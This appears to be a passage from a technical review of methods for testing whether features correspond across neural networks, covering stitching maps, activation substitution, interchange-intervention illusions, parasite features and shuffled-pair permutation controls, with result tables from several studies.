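Grant argues that stitching is easier to pass than MAS, partly because a stitching map can use information that has no effect in the source network. Suppose network A has two neurons, p and q, that both hold the count, but its later layers read only p. A stitching map can take the count from q and still make network B behave perfectly. MAS discourages this because it also tests swaps between two runs of A, and swapping q fails because it doesn't change A's behaviour.

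The second reason is that stitching overwrites B's entire state, so the map only has to produce one workable state for each behaviour. It doesn't have to reproduce the other variation normally found in B's states. A MAS swap leaves the remaining coordinates at their base values, so the substituted part has to work with whatever those values are.

In the counting GRUs, a stitching map limited to two dimensions worked almost perfectly, while DAS and MAS needed about four. Both explanations fit this result, so it doesn't show that the map used directions that the source network doesn't use. One could test this by ablating those directions in A before applying the map and measuring how much performance drops. MAS doesn't fully rule out the problem, because its within-network swaps only encourage the shared subspace to exclude irrelevant activity during training, and Grant acknowledges that some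 may remain.

### An accurate map that disabled the receiving model

Grant trained his maps on the networks' behaviour. A map fitted only to predict activations may fail when its output is substituted into the target network, even if its predictions are close. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped the activations of the language model Pythia-160M to those of the larger Pythia-410M. They gave both models the same 396 questions, each of which required combining several facts. With activations scaled to the same length, their linear map explained 88% of the variance, and its predictions had an average cosine of 0.97 with the real activations. They then wrote various states into the larger model at a fixed layer and counted how often its output contained the correct answer.

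| State written into Pythia-410M | Outputs with the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8% |
| Its own state, written back | 8.8% |
| Its own state plus 0.01 times the mapped state | 9.3% |
| Mapped state, rescaled to normal length | 0.8% |
| Mapped state from a different question | 0.5% |
| Mapped state, not rescaled | 0.3% |
| Zeros | 0.3% |
| Random vector of normal length | 0.0% |

Writing the model's own state back changed nothing, so the injection code works. This run also sets the ceiling, because the donor and base are the same question. Replacing the state with zeros sets the floor, and the rescaled mapped state recovers about 6% of the gap between the two. The apparent gain from adding a little of the mapped state is too small to distinguish from chance.

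The mapped vectors were initially about 80 times too short, but correcting their length hardly helped. Even with a cosine of 0.97, two vectors of equal length are separated by almost a quarter of that length, and the error may fall in directions that the larger model depends on.

The mapped state from the right question led to about three correct outputs and the mapped state from a different question to about two, compared with 35 in the unmodified run. Zhang and Xin interpret the result for mismatched questions as evidence that the mapped state retains some information about the particular question, but these numbers are too small to support that.

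The experiment is also a poor test of whether one model can help another, because the larger model could barely do the task and giving it text written by the smaller model didn't help either. The evidence that replacing the larger model's state does damage is much clearer, but it comes from one pair of models, one layer and one kind of map. Zhang and Xin propose training future maps on their effect in the receiving model. This may well work better, but success would then be weaker evidence that the two models already matched.

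### Retrieval and injection in four models

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared similarity, prediction and substitution on the same four models. Three, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, are decoder-only models, in which each token receives information only from earlier ones. The fourth, FLAN-T5-base, has an encoder that processes text in both directions.

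CKA between middle layers was 0.16–0.42 among the decoder-only models and at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. A rank-based index, which compares each item's nearest neighbours in the two models, did not separate FLAN-T5 from the rest. Oddly, CKA was about 0.81 between untrained copies of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 but about 0.01 between the trained models. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few dimensions with very large activations in the trained models.

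He then trained a small neural network for each pair to map the source's middle layer to the target's, and tested retrieval on 20 new questions.

For the injection test, the target model received only the prompt "Answer:". The program replaced the middle-layer state at the last token with the mapped state of one of ten donor questions, and the model generated up to 25 tokens. A trial succeeded if the target's own representation of the generated text was closer to its representation of the donor question than to those of the other 19 questions. In the control condition, the mapped state came from a different question. Each condition had 30 trials, with three random seeds for each of the ten questions.

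| Source and target | Retrieval (chance 5%) | Injection, right question | Injection, wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Retrieval was far above chance for all three decoder-only pairs, but injection had a significant effect in only one (p = 0.047 after correction for testing three pairs). The pair with the best retrieval had no successful injections.

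Even the positive result is fragile. It consists of seven successes in 30 trials, and the three trials for each question used the same mapped state, so they aren't independent. If the analysis counted questions instead of trials, the result would remain significant only if all seven successes came from different questions. Cárdenas Piepereit has released the text of every trial, so others can check whether they did. He fixed the success criterion in advance and describes the effect as modest. AI agents wrote and ran the code, did the statistical analysis and drafted the paper under his direction, which is another reason for an independent replication.

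The text generated in successful trials rarely contained the right answer. The state for "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle, and the state for a question about bicycle wheels led to text about the number of legs on animals. The injected state apparently carried the general subject but not enough of the question for the model to answer it.

The failures with Mistral are hard to interpret because the experiment included only the right-question and wrong-question conditions. It didn't test whether substituting Mistral's own state for a question would have an effect at that layer and token. If it would, the failures are probably due to the map. Otherwise, the test can't show whether Mistral's representations match those of the other models.

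### Swapping latents between languages

When source and target come from the same network run in two languages, a researcher can skip the fitted map and assume that each latent corresponds to itself. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this assumption in five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They gave the models school mathematics problems in six languages and kept only those that a model solved in all six.

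They trained two SAEs at each of 78 layers, an ordinary one and a geometry-invariant one. The geometry-invariant SAE was also trained to give similar latent values to solutions of the same problem, whatever the language. Both allowed 128 active latents at a time.

For each pair of languages, the researchers found the latents that were active in both solutions of a problem. They replaced those latents' values in one run with their values from the other, added back the SAE's reconstruction error, and measured the KL divergence in the model's next-token probabilities at the end of its reasoning. They then subtracted the average divergence for swaps within one language and divided by the number of latents swapped. A lower result means the latents are more interchangeable.

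| Model | Active latents shared between languages, ordinary SAE | Average gain in CKA from the new SAE | Layers where interchangeability improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

CKA rose at nearly every layer, but interchangeability improved at only 39 of the 78. Llama had the largest gains in CKA, yet its interchangeability improved at fewer than half of its layers, and Gemma's worsened at every one. A higher CKA between languages therefore did not predict whether the latents could replace each other.

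The result for the Qwen models is less clear than 25 out of 25 makes it look, because the score divides by the number of latents swapped, and the new SAE increased that number. At layer 17 of the smaller Qwen model, the change per latent fell by more than a third, but the SAE shared about two and a half times as many latents, so the total change rose by about half. The total also rose at five other Qwen layers that count as improvements. The total isn't an ideal measure either, since swapping more latents will usually change more.

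The donor and base are also solutions to the same problem, so the swap should change nothing, and latents with no effect would pass the test. Bogdanov and Huang addressed this with two controls at seven representative layers, using both SAEs. Values from a different problem were more disruptive in 12 of 14 comparisons, and values shuffled among the shared latents were more disruptive in 13 of 14. The swapped values therefore usually affect the output and depend on the problem. A stricter test would take the donor from a problem with a different answer and check whether the output moves towards that answer.

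Overlap in active latents can also be weak evidence that two languages share a calculation. At layer 15 of Gemma, two languages shared 96% of the ordinary SAE's active latents, yet swapping their values changed the most likely next token in 63% of cases. This may be because swapping almost every latent also transfers the donor's language, in which case the token should be expected to change. The latents shared most consistently across the five models mostly tracked the end of a sentence or the phrase that introduces an answer, so even a successful swap is limited evidence that the calculation itself is shared.

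### Steering vectors and SAE features that carried over

*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that linear maps can transfer causal features. For pairs of models from the same family, the researchers fitted a linear map with a fixed offset in each direction. They trained the maps to predict the other model's activations and to undo each other. They first used the maps for whole-layer stitching and measured next-token loss.

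| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

These stitched networks work, with losses clearly below the 10.8 or so that would come from guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's or Pythia's vocabulary. But only GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium did about as well as the smaller model alone. The other five combinations did worse than either of the models they combined.

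The Pythia result looks much better than Zhang and Xin's, but the experiments differ in several ways. Chen and colleagues fitted their map to activations at their original length and measured loss on ordinary web text, which a damaged model can still predict to some extent. Answering a question that combines several facts is a harder test.

They also transferred steering vectors between the two Gemma models. For each of several European languages, they subtracted a model's average activation on English text from its average on text in that language. They mapped this direction into the other model and held that model's activations at a fixed strength along it. The receiving model then answered 163 prompts, none of which asked for a particular language. They compared the results with a baseline without steering and a ceiling that used a steering vector computed from the receiving model itself.

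On average across languages, the transferred vectors steered the models towards the intended language. For individual languages, transfer tended either to work well or to fail, with the ratio of the transferred vector's success to that of the model's own vector clustering near 0 and near 1. Transfer worked better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

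The test may succeed partly because the map supplies only a direction. The strength comes from the receiving model's own activations on text in the intended language, so an error of scale like the one in Zhang and Xin's map would not affect the result. The test shows that the mapped direction can cause the predicted behaviour in the receiving model, but not that a value read from the source on a particular input can replace the target's value.

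The same maps can convert a whole SAE from the smaller model to the larger one. The converted SAE was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, but starting training from it reduced the computation needed by 30–50% at high levels of accuracy. That saving is useful even if the individual latents don't have the same causal role in both models.

Chen and colleagues measured how well each SAE feature transferred by correlating estimates of its contribution to the next token before and after the transfer. Features that respond to sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. They acknowledge that this measure is purely correlational.

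The researchers did intervene on one transferred feature. In GPT-2 small, the feature helps switch off a later attention head by directing the head's attention to the marker at the start of the text. Removing the feature's contribution to the head's input reduced that attention. After transferring the feature to GPT-2 medium, they found one head on which it had the same effect and another on which it had the opposite effect. Since they had searched for suitable heads, it would help to know how often a random direction passes the same search.

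## Checking that a successful substitution is not misleading

Model B may answer "Thursday" after a substitution even though its target feature has a different function from the source feature. One common reason is how researchers train the map.

### Maps trained to produce the right answer

In model stitching, researchers usually freeze both half-networks and adjust the map between them until the combination gives correct answers. Grant's comparison of stitching with his own method suggested that the map can then produce any activation that leads to the right answer, even one that would never normally occur in the receiving network.

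Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that a substitution can succeed even when the source contains little information. They trained one network to recognise ten colours in plain coloured images, and another to recognise greyscale handwritten digits. They then paired each colour with a digit class and trained a linear map from the first network into the second, using only the coloured images. At all five layers tested, the stitched network assigned 100% of the coloured test images to the paired digit class, compared with 99.0% accuracy for the digit network on digits. The coloured images contained no digits, so the map can't have passed on information about digit shapes.

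Substitution can succeed without a source network. Smith and colleagues drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to make thousands of artificial activations around each. These worked as input to a digit-recognising network. In another test, they stitched a digit network to itself with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to come out as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers.

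They also tried larger image networks. Ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. The "stylised" network in the table below learned from photographs altered so that texture no longer indicates the class, so it relies on shape instead.

| Source | Receiving network | Accuracy, map before the first block | Accuracy, map before the final classifier | Receiving network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
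| ImageNet | Stylised | 58.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised | ImageNet | 10.6% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Birdsong | 15.4% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered random noise | ImageNet | 4.8% | 100% | 76.1% |

The high scores just before the final classifier show little more than that the source network separates its own classes. The classifier is a linear map, so training another linear map in front of it is almost the same as training a new classifier on the source's activations. The colour and digit result is stronger evidence because it also holds at early layers, where most of the receiving network still has to process the mapped value.

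Smith and colleagues attribute their results to clustering. If the source puts each class in a tight cluster, the map only has to send each cluster to a place that the receiving network assigns to the right class. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to make the random clusters overlap.

### Fitting the map to activations instead

Instead of training the map on answers, a researcher can fit it to the target's real activations. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, call this direct matching, and call training on answers task-loss matching. They compared the two methods on ten convolutional image networks and ten small vision transformers, trained on the same images from different seeds. They repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test between networks and also ran it within single networks. The table shows how often each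 method picked the layer in the same position.

| Measure | Same network, convolutional | Same network, transformer | Other network, convolutional | Other network, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, size of error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |

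Chance is 12.5% for the convolutional networks and 8.3% for the transformers. Task-loss matching often rated a different layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. Part of this may be noise, since many stitched networks were almost as accurate as the original, so tiny differences decided the ranking. But high accuracy between distant layers is itself the problem. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) had already reported unexpectedly high accuracy in small networks in *Model Stitching*.

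Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from unusual ones. The detectors separated most of the activations produced by task-loss maps from real ones almost perfectly, although the receiving networks classified the mapped activations correctly. This happened even with some maps from a layer to itself, which started out as the identity and needed no training. With direct matching, the mapped activations looked normal to the detectors whenever the stitched network was accurate.

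A map trained on the task can succeed without producing values that resemble the target's normal ones, so a substitution experiment should check for this resemblance. A map fitted directly to the target's activations can match them closely and still fail in the receiving network, as Zhang and Xin's Pythia map did. Success is therefore better evidence for a correspondence when the map was fitted directly than when it was trained on the task. Failure counts more heavily against a correspondence when the map was trained on the task, provided that the training had a fair chance of finding a good map. By this standard, Chen and colleagues' steering results avoid the problem of misleading success, since they fitted their maps to activations. Grant's Model Alignment Search is more exposed to it because it trains on behaviour, although its swaps within each network restrict what the maps can do.

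### Inputs that the source network can't tell apart

Direct matching doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) trained a network on photographs with added pixels whose colour indicated the class. They stitched it into a network trained on the unaltered photographs. The deep layers scored as highly similar even under direct matching, although one network relied on the pixels and the other on the objects.

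Their remedy changes the images used to fit the map:

1. Take a real image, such as a cat with its coloured pixels, and record the source network's activation.
2. Start from random noise and adjust it until the source network's activation is almost the same.
3. Run the receiving network on this synthetic image, and fit the map to reproduce its activations or its output.
4. Test the map on real images.

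If the source network relies on the coloured pixels, the synthetic image may contain little else. The receiving network won't recognise a cat in it, so the map learns to turn the source's "cat" activation into the activation that the receiving network produces for near-noise. On real images, the stitched network's predictions then differ from the receiving network's.

With this method, agreement between the pixel-reliant network and the ordinary one quickly fell to chance. It fell less sharply for networks that differed only in their seeds. Networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations (tiny changes to an image that cause mistakes) agreed more with each other than ordinary networks did, which fits earlier findings that each ordinary network ignores its own idiosyncratic set of input changes. A low score can therefore mean that two networks differ on strange synthetic images but treat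 natural ones alike. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of true functional similarity to show which score is right. They tested only image classifiers, and the method would be harder to use on text, which can't be adjusted as smoothly as pixels.

### Pathways that are silent in normal operation

A swap within a subspace can also mislead when both inputs go through the same network, with no map between models. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how this happens.

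Suppose a layer has two neurons, *a* and *b*, and the network's output equals *b*. Neuron *a* is 1 on the donor input and −1 on the base input, but it has no effect on later layers. Neuron *b* is 0 on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like *a* disconnected and a direction like *b* dormant.

Now a researcher swaps the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The donor's value along *v* is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the swap adds √2 × v, which is (1, 1):

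(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

| What the researcher replaces in the base run | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| *a* only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| *b* only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal differs between the inputs because of *a* and affects the output because of *b*. Swapping it creates an activation that neither input produces. A search such as DAS favors directions that change the output when swapped, so it can find the diagonal even though the network never uses that direction to pass on the feature.

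Makelov and colleagues found such a case on the task with Mary and John. DAS identified a direction that seemed to encode the positions of the names. The direction was inside an MLP layer, a block that processes each token position separately, and earlier work had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. The inside of an MLP layer is especially prone to the illusion because it typically has several times as many dimensions as the layer's output, so most directions in it can be disconnected. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone, and they found a direction there for the same information that passed further tests of its role. They also use the illusion to explain why editing a stored fact can succeed in layers that don't seem to store it.

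Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that a direction may be faithful even if part of it has no effect on later layers, because a network can write a feature along a direction that later layers read only partly (as summarised in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). If the donor activation in the example were (1, 1) and the base activation were (−1, −1), the diagonal swap would change the output from −1 to 1. Half of the diagonal would still be disconnected, but *b* would actually carry the feature.

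The reply is right that a disconnected part of a direction does not prove an illusion. Swapping only *b*, the part that later layers read, can still distinguish the two cases. This swap has the full effect in Wu and colleagues' case and none in the original example. Replacing the whole layer's activation with the donor's is another useful check. If the subspace swap works but the full swap does nothing, the result is suspicious but not conclusive, because the layer may contain two real signals that normally cancel out.

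Ablating the target direction won't reliably expose the illusion. Removing the diagonal component from the base activation (−1, 0) leaves (−½, ½), so the output changes from 0 to ½ and the direction appears to matter. But setting both neurons to zero leaves the output at 0.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when neither direction is silent. They imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly. One direction separates sentences about a man from sentences about a woman, and another determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A suitable map can combine the two directions so that swapping the subject's gender changes "is" to "are". The model would then seem to compute the verb's number from the subject's gender, which no competent model does. Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature.

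How easily this happens depends on the map. Suppose the two directions are at right angles, and the donor and base differ by Δ along the gender direction but not at all along the number direction. Swapping a direction at an angle θ to the gender direction moves the activation along the number direction by

Δ × sin θ × cos θ

This is never more than Δ/2, so a rotation may not move the activation far enough to change the verb. A general linear map can multiply the movement by any factor.

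Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can produce a parasite feature under three conditions. One direction must separate the inputs into two clusters, and a large enough movement along another direction must switch the output. The clusters must also be compact enough that the multiplication needed to switch the output between clusters doesn't switch it within a cluster. A similar theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions.

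A rotation followed by a general linear map on just two coordinates was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1B. The researchers then tested a more plausible claim, that Llama-3.1-8B uses a carry variable to add two-digit numbers. If the base is 27 + 64 and the donor is 18 + 11, which needs no carry, a successful swap should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using rotations alone had not found such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map produced one that worked well in swaps.

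Two checks suggest that the carry variable was a parasite. First, the researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the answer changed. The sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For subject-verb agreement, where the feature is real, each group of inputs already lay in the region that produced its own output. Second, ablating both dimensions together reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after ablating random pairs of dimensions. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that another part of the model could compensate for the ablation and hide a larger role. Llama may also represent the carry in a nonlinear form that this search would miss, so the result is evidence against the variable they found but does not rule out another.

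The researchers also used the difference between sums with and without a carry to change answers by amounts other than 10. They suspect that other methods, including SAEs, could also produce parasite features. Substituting a single SAE latent seems open to this problem, because the encoder reads the latent along one direction and the decoder writes it along another.

### Unrestricted nonlinear maps

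*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm if the alignment map can be any invertible function, however irregular.

A simplified argument shows how every swap can succeed even though the network never computed the variable being tested. Suppose a network receives a finite set of inputs and has a different activation for each. The map can give each activation two new coordinates, one for the variable and one that identifies the input. A swap combines the donor's value of the variable with the base's identity. If the two inputs differ in the variable, no real input has this combination, so the map can be built to pair it with an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts.

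This version needs four assumptions:

- The map can be any invertible function.
- Different inputs produce different activations, so that nothing about the input is lost. Sutter and colleagues accept this for transformers.
- The researcher only swaps values that come from real inputs, and doesn't set the variable to arbitrary values.
- For every answer the algorithm might predict, enough activations at that layer lead the network to give it.

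Under these assumptions, a perfect score gives no information about the network. Testing on new inputs helps detect a map that has memorised its training examples, but a flexible map can still pass by learning to compute the variable itself, as the map in the earlier example did by multiplying two source features.

Restricting the map makes it possible for a false claim to fail. For example, a search limited to rotations found no carry variable in Llama, although the theorem for unrestricted maps guarantees that some map would have found one. However, networks may store some features nonlinearly, and a linear map can miss them. Parasite features show that even a linear map can give a misleading success. When only a flexible map works, the researcher needs independent evidence that the network uses the variable, such as an ablation that damages the behaviour more than control ablations do.

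### Carrying the answer or the context instead of the feature

A substituted value may act through a normal pathway and still carry something other than the claimed feature. In Cárdenas Piepereit's injection experiment, for example, it may carry the general subject of the donor question.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested attention heads from three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts about arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. He looked for heads with three properties: ablating them damaged one kind of task more than the others, a simple classifier could read the task from their activations, and restoring the original activation after an ablation repaired the damage. He then moved the activation into another prompt to test whether this also transferred the requested computation.

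Suppose the base prompt asks for 8 − 2 and the donor asks for 8 + 2. If the head carries the instruction to add, the swap should push the base answer from 6 towards 10. But the head may instead carry the donor's answer, 10, or general information about the prompt. Quirke used these controls to distinguish the explanations:

| Control donor | Example for the base 8 − 2 | What an equally large effect would suggest |
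|---|---|---|
| Same answer, different computation | 5 × 2 | The head carries the answer "10" |
| Same computation as the base, different wording | "Take 2 away from 8" | The effect is not specific to addition |
| The base prompt itself | 8 − 2 | The swapping procedure is faulty |

The sums are illustrations, but Quirke's results on clock times show the kind of error the second control can detect. Ablating five selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 on clock times and by at most 0.486 on other tasks. For the leading head, restoring its activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209, which looks like a successful transfer, but a donor that asked for subtraction, like the base prompt, raised it by 1.338. The head's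 activation evidently carried some general context that made several related answers more likely.

The same-answer control also mattered for another candidate, a small subspace of one Qwen head that carries information about choosing from an ordered set. Injecting the subspace's content from a donor raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 0.222, and stronger injections had larger effects. But donors that had the same answer and used a different computation had a similar effect, and the injection didn't change which answer ranked first, even on prompts where the model was nearly undecided.

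Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed all three earlier tests, mainly because they mattered while the model was reading the prompt. None transferred the computation. The swap had either almost no effect or an effect similar to that of the controls. For one Llama head that tracked properties of digits, restoring its activation after ablation undid all the damage, but moving that activation to another prompt changed the log-probability by only 0.001.

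These failures don't prove that the heads lack the computation. The base prompt still asks for subtraction, so other heads can still carry that instruction after the swap. Quirke also had no example of a swap that overrode an explicit instruction in these models, so there was no known success to compare the failures with. A vector that represents a task raised Qwen's success from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt asked for the opposite. In a small network trained for the purpose, overriding an instruction worked with one of three seeds. The main test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 items per task, and Quirke reports no confidence intervals for many of these.

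A different choice of donor can separate the answer from the computation more directly. If the base is 8 − 2 and the donor is 5 + 4, substituting the output of a head that carries the instruction to add should make the model answer 10, while substituting one that carries the donor's answer should make it answer 9. The museum example allows a similar test. The claim was that the subspace tracks which day a text names, so the donor could be "The museum closes the day after Wednesday". If the mapped value makes model B answer "Wednesday", it carries the named day. If model B answers "Thursday", the value carries the answer that model A worked out, and the original claim is wrong.

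## Shuffling the semantic pairs and running the other null comparisons

The donors in the museum example test one rival explanation at a time. Shuffling tests the broader explanation that correctly matching source to target contributes nothing to the result. The researcher keeps the same items, features and settings, randomizes the matching, and repeats the analysis. Papers use the term "shuffled pairs" for at least four such controls, which rule out different explanations.

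### Four kinds of shuffle

Suppose a researcher has English sentences with their French translations, and a map that predicts French activations from English ones.

| What the researcher shuffles | Rival explanation this tests |
|---|---|
| The sentence pairs used to fit the map | The map scores well because it is flexible or predicts a typical activation |
| The assignment of source features to target features | Any two features from these activations would match as well |
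| The donors during substitution | Any realistic mapped value would have the same effect |
| The sentence pairs, but only within a category | Source and target share the category, such as the topic, and nothing more specific |

The researcher shuffles the sentence pairs by giving each English sentence a random French partner, in both the fitting and held-out sets, and then refits the map. This map can learn little beyond the average French activation, so it should explain almost no variance and retrieve sentences at chance. The cosine between its predictions and the real French activations may still be high if the researcher hasn't centred the activations, because their average can point in nearly the same direction as every activation. A cosine of 0.9 for the true pairs is therefore not evidence of a match if shuffled pairs also give 0.9.

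To shuffle features, by contrast, the researcher has to keep the linear map fixed and reassign its inputs or outputs. If the researcher instead reorders the source features and then refits the map, each feature gets its old weights in a new position and every prediction stays the same.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gives a simple example of a donor control within single models. It copies activations from one prompt into a related prompt about the same item, and compares the effect with 50 control rounds in which the activations come from a different item. In every model, the same-item activations restored more of the original behaviour than the best of the 50 controls.

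A wrong-donor control tests different things depending on what the wrong donor shares with the right one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses wrong donors that follow the same rule as the right donor but contain different tokens. Any effect that remains must come from something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens. The paper requires the right donor to outperform this control, but if the activations carry only the abstract rule, the two should perform equally well.

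Testing a wrong donor is uninformative when the right one fails too, as in Zhang and Xin's Pythia experiment, where both left the larger model almost unable to answer. Zhang and Xin could also exchange states only between prompts of equal length, so 13 of the 396 questions had no partner and kept their own state in the "shuffled" condition. A second version left such questions out and gave nearly the same result.

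Shuffling within a category is the strictest of the four null comparisons. Suppose 100 sentences cover ten topics equally, and source and target encode only the topic. Retrieval will then be right about 10% of the time. A full shuffle gives about 1%, so the match looks strong. Shuffling within topics also gives about 10%, which shows that the match reflects only the topic.

Many items belong to several categories, so *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) groups concepts that have exactly the same set of broader categories and shuffles within each group. The groups also have to be large enough. When *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured agreement between vision models within object categories, shuffled images scored about as high as correctly matched ones. The paper attributes this to having only 12 images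 per category, so the result doesn't show whether the models agree on individual images.

### The permutation test

One shuffle gives a rough comparison. Many shuffles give a null distribution, the range of scores to expect if the matching didn't matter:

1. Compute the score with the correct pairs.
2. Shuffle the pairs and repeat every step that used them, including the choice of settings, the fitting of the map and any selection of layers or features.
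3. Do this R times, with a new shuffle each time, and count the number b that score at least as high as the correct pairs.
4. Compute p = (1 + b) / (1 + R).

The added ones count the correct pairing itself, which is another random arrangement if the matching doesn't matter. They also prevent a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify.

| Number of shuffles | p if none scores as high | p if one does | p if four do |
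|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

With 19 shuffles, p can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, even if the correct pairs outscore every shuffle. A claim of p < 0.05 therefore needs at least 20 shuffles, and with exactly 20, the correct pairs must outscore all of them. The 50 wrong-donor rounds described above would allow a p as low as 1/51, or about 0.02.

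Refitting the map after each shuffle matters because a flexible map can partly fit even meaningless pairs. If the researcher fits the map once and shuffles afterwards, the null scores don't reflect how well it can fit such pairs, and a real score computed on the fitting data will look better than it should.

The test also assumes that the items are interchangeable when the matching doesn't matter. Tokens from one document usually aren't, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations. Shuffling tokens freely destroys this similarity as well as the matching, so two unrelated features that both change slowly through a text can score higher than their shuffled pairings. One can shuffle whole documents instead, or use a circular shift. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) does the latter for brain recordings, sliding one sequence along the other and wrapping the end around to the beginning. This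 keeps the order within each sequence almost intact, but a sequence of n windows has only n − 1 such shifts, so a short recording can't produce a very small p-value.

A small p-value shows that the matching matters, but not how much. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) therefore also reports how far the score rises above a high percentile of the null distribution, as a share of the distance from that percentile to a perfect score. If 95% of shuffles score below 0.80 and a perfect score is 1, a score of 0.85 becomes (0.85 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.25.

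### Correcting for the search

If a researcher compares one source latent with 10,000 unrelated target latents and accepts every match with p below 0.05, about 500 will pass by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Each match would then need a p-value of at most 0.000005, which requires at least 199,999 shuffles.

Repeating the whole search after each shuffle takes less computation. In each round, the researcher shuffles the inputs once, compares the source with all 10,000 targets, and keeps only the highest score. Comparing the real highest score with the 999 from shuffled inputs gives a p-value with its usual meaning. Gröger and colleagues apply this to searches over pairs of layers, using the same shuffle for every layer of the second model. In their simulations with unrelated representations, the highest CKA rose with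 the number of layers. Repeating the search removed this effect, but correcting each layer pair separately did not. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure.

Testing several separate claims still requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Holm's method limits the chance of accepting even one false claim, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of accepted claims that are false. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) uses both, in different analyses.

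Researchers should select feature pairs on one set of documents and test them on another, because the highest of 10,000 correlations is partly due to chance and tends to be lower on new texts. If they select 20 pairs this way, they don't have to repeat the search for each shuffle, and they only have to correct for 20 tests.

### Biased and debiased CKA

A shuffle can also show that a similarity index is faulty. CKA compares the two networks' tables of dot products between inputs, and the diagonal of each table holds every input's dot product with itself. These entries are never negative, and shuffling the inputs only moves them along the diagonal, so they contribute to the score whether or not the inputs match.

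The effect is large when a representation has more neurons than there are inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for unrelated random data. If both representations have P neurons and there are N inputs, it reduces to

expected CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

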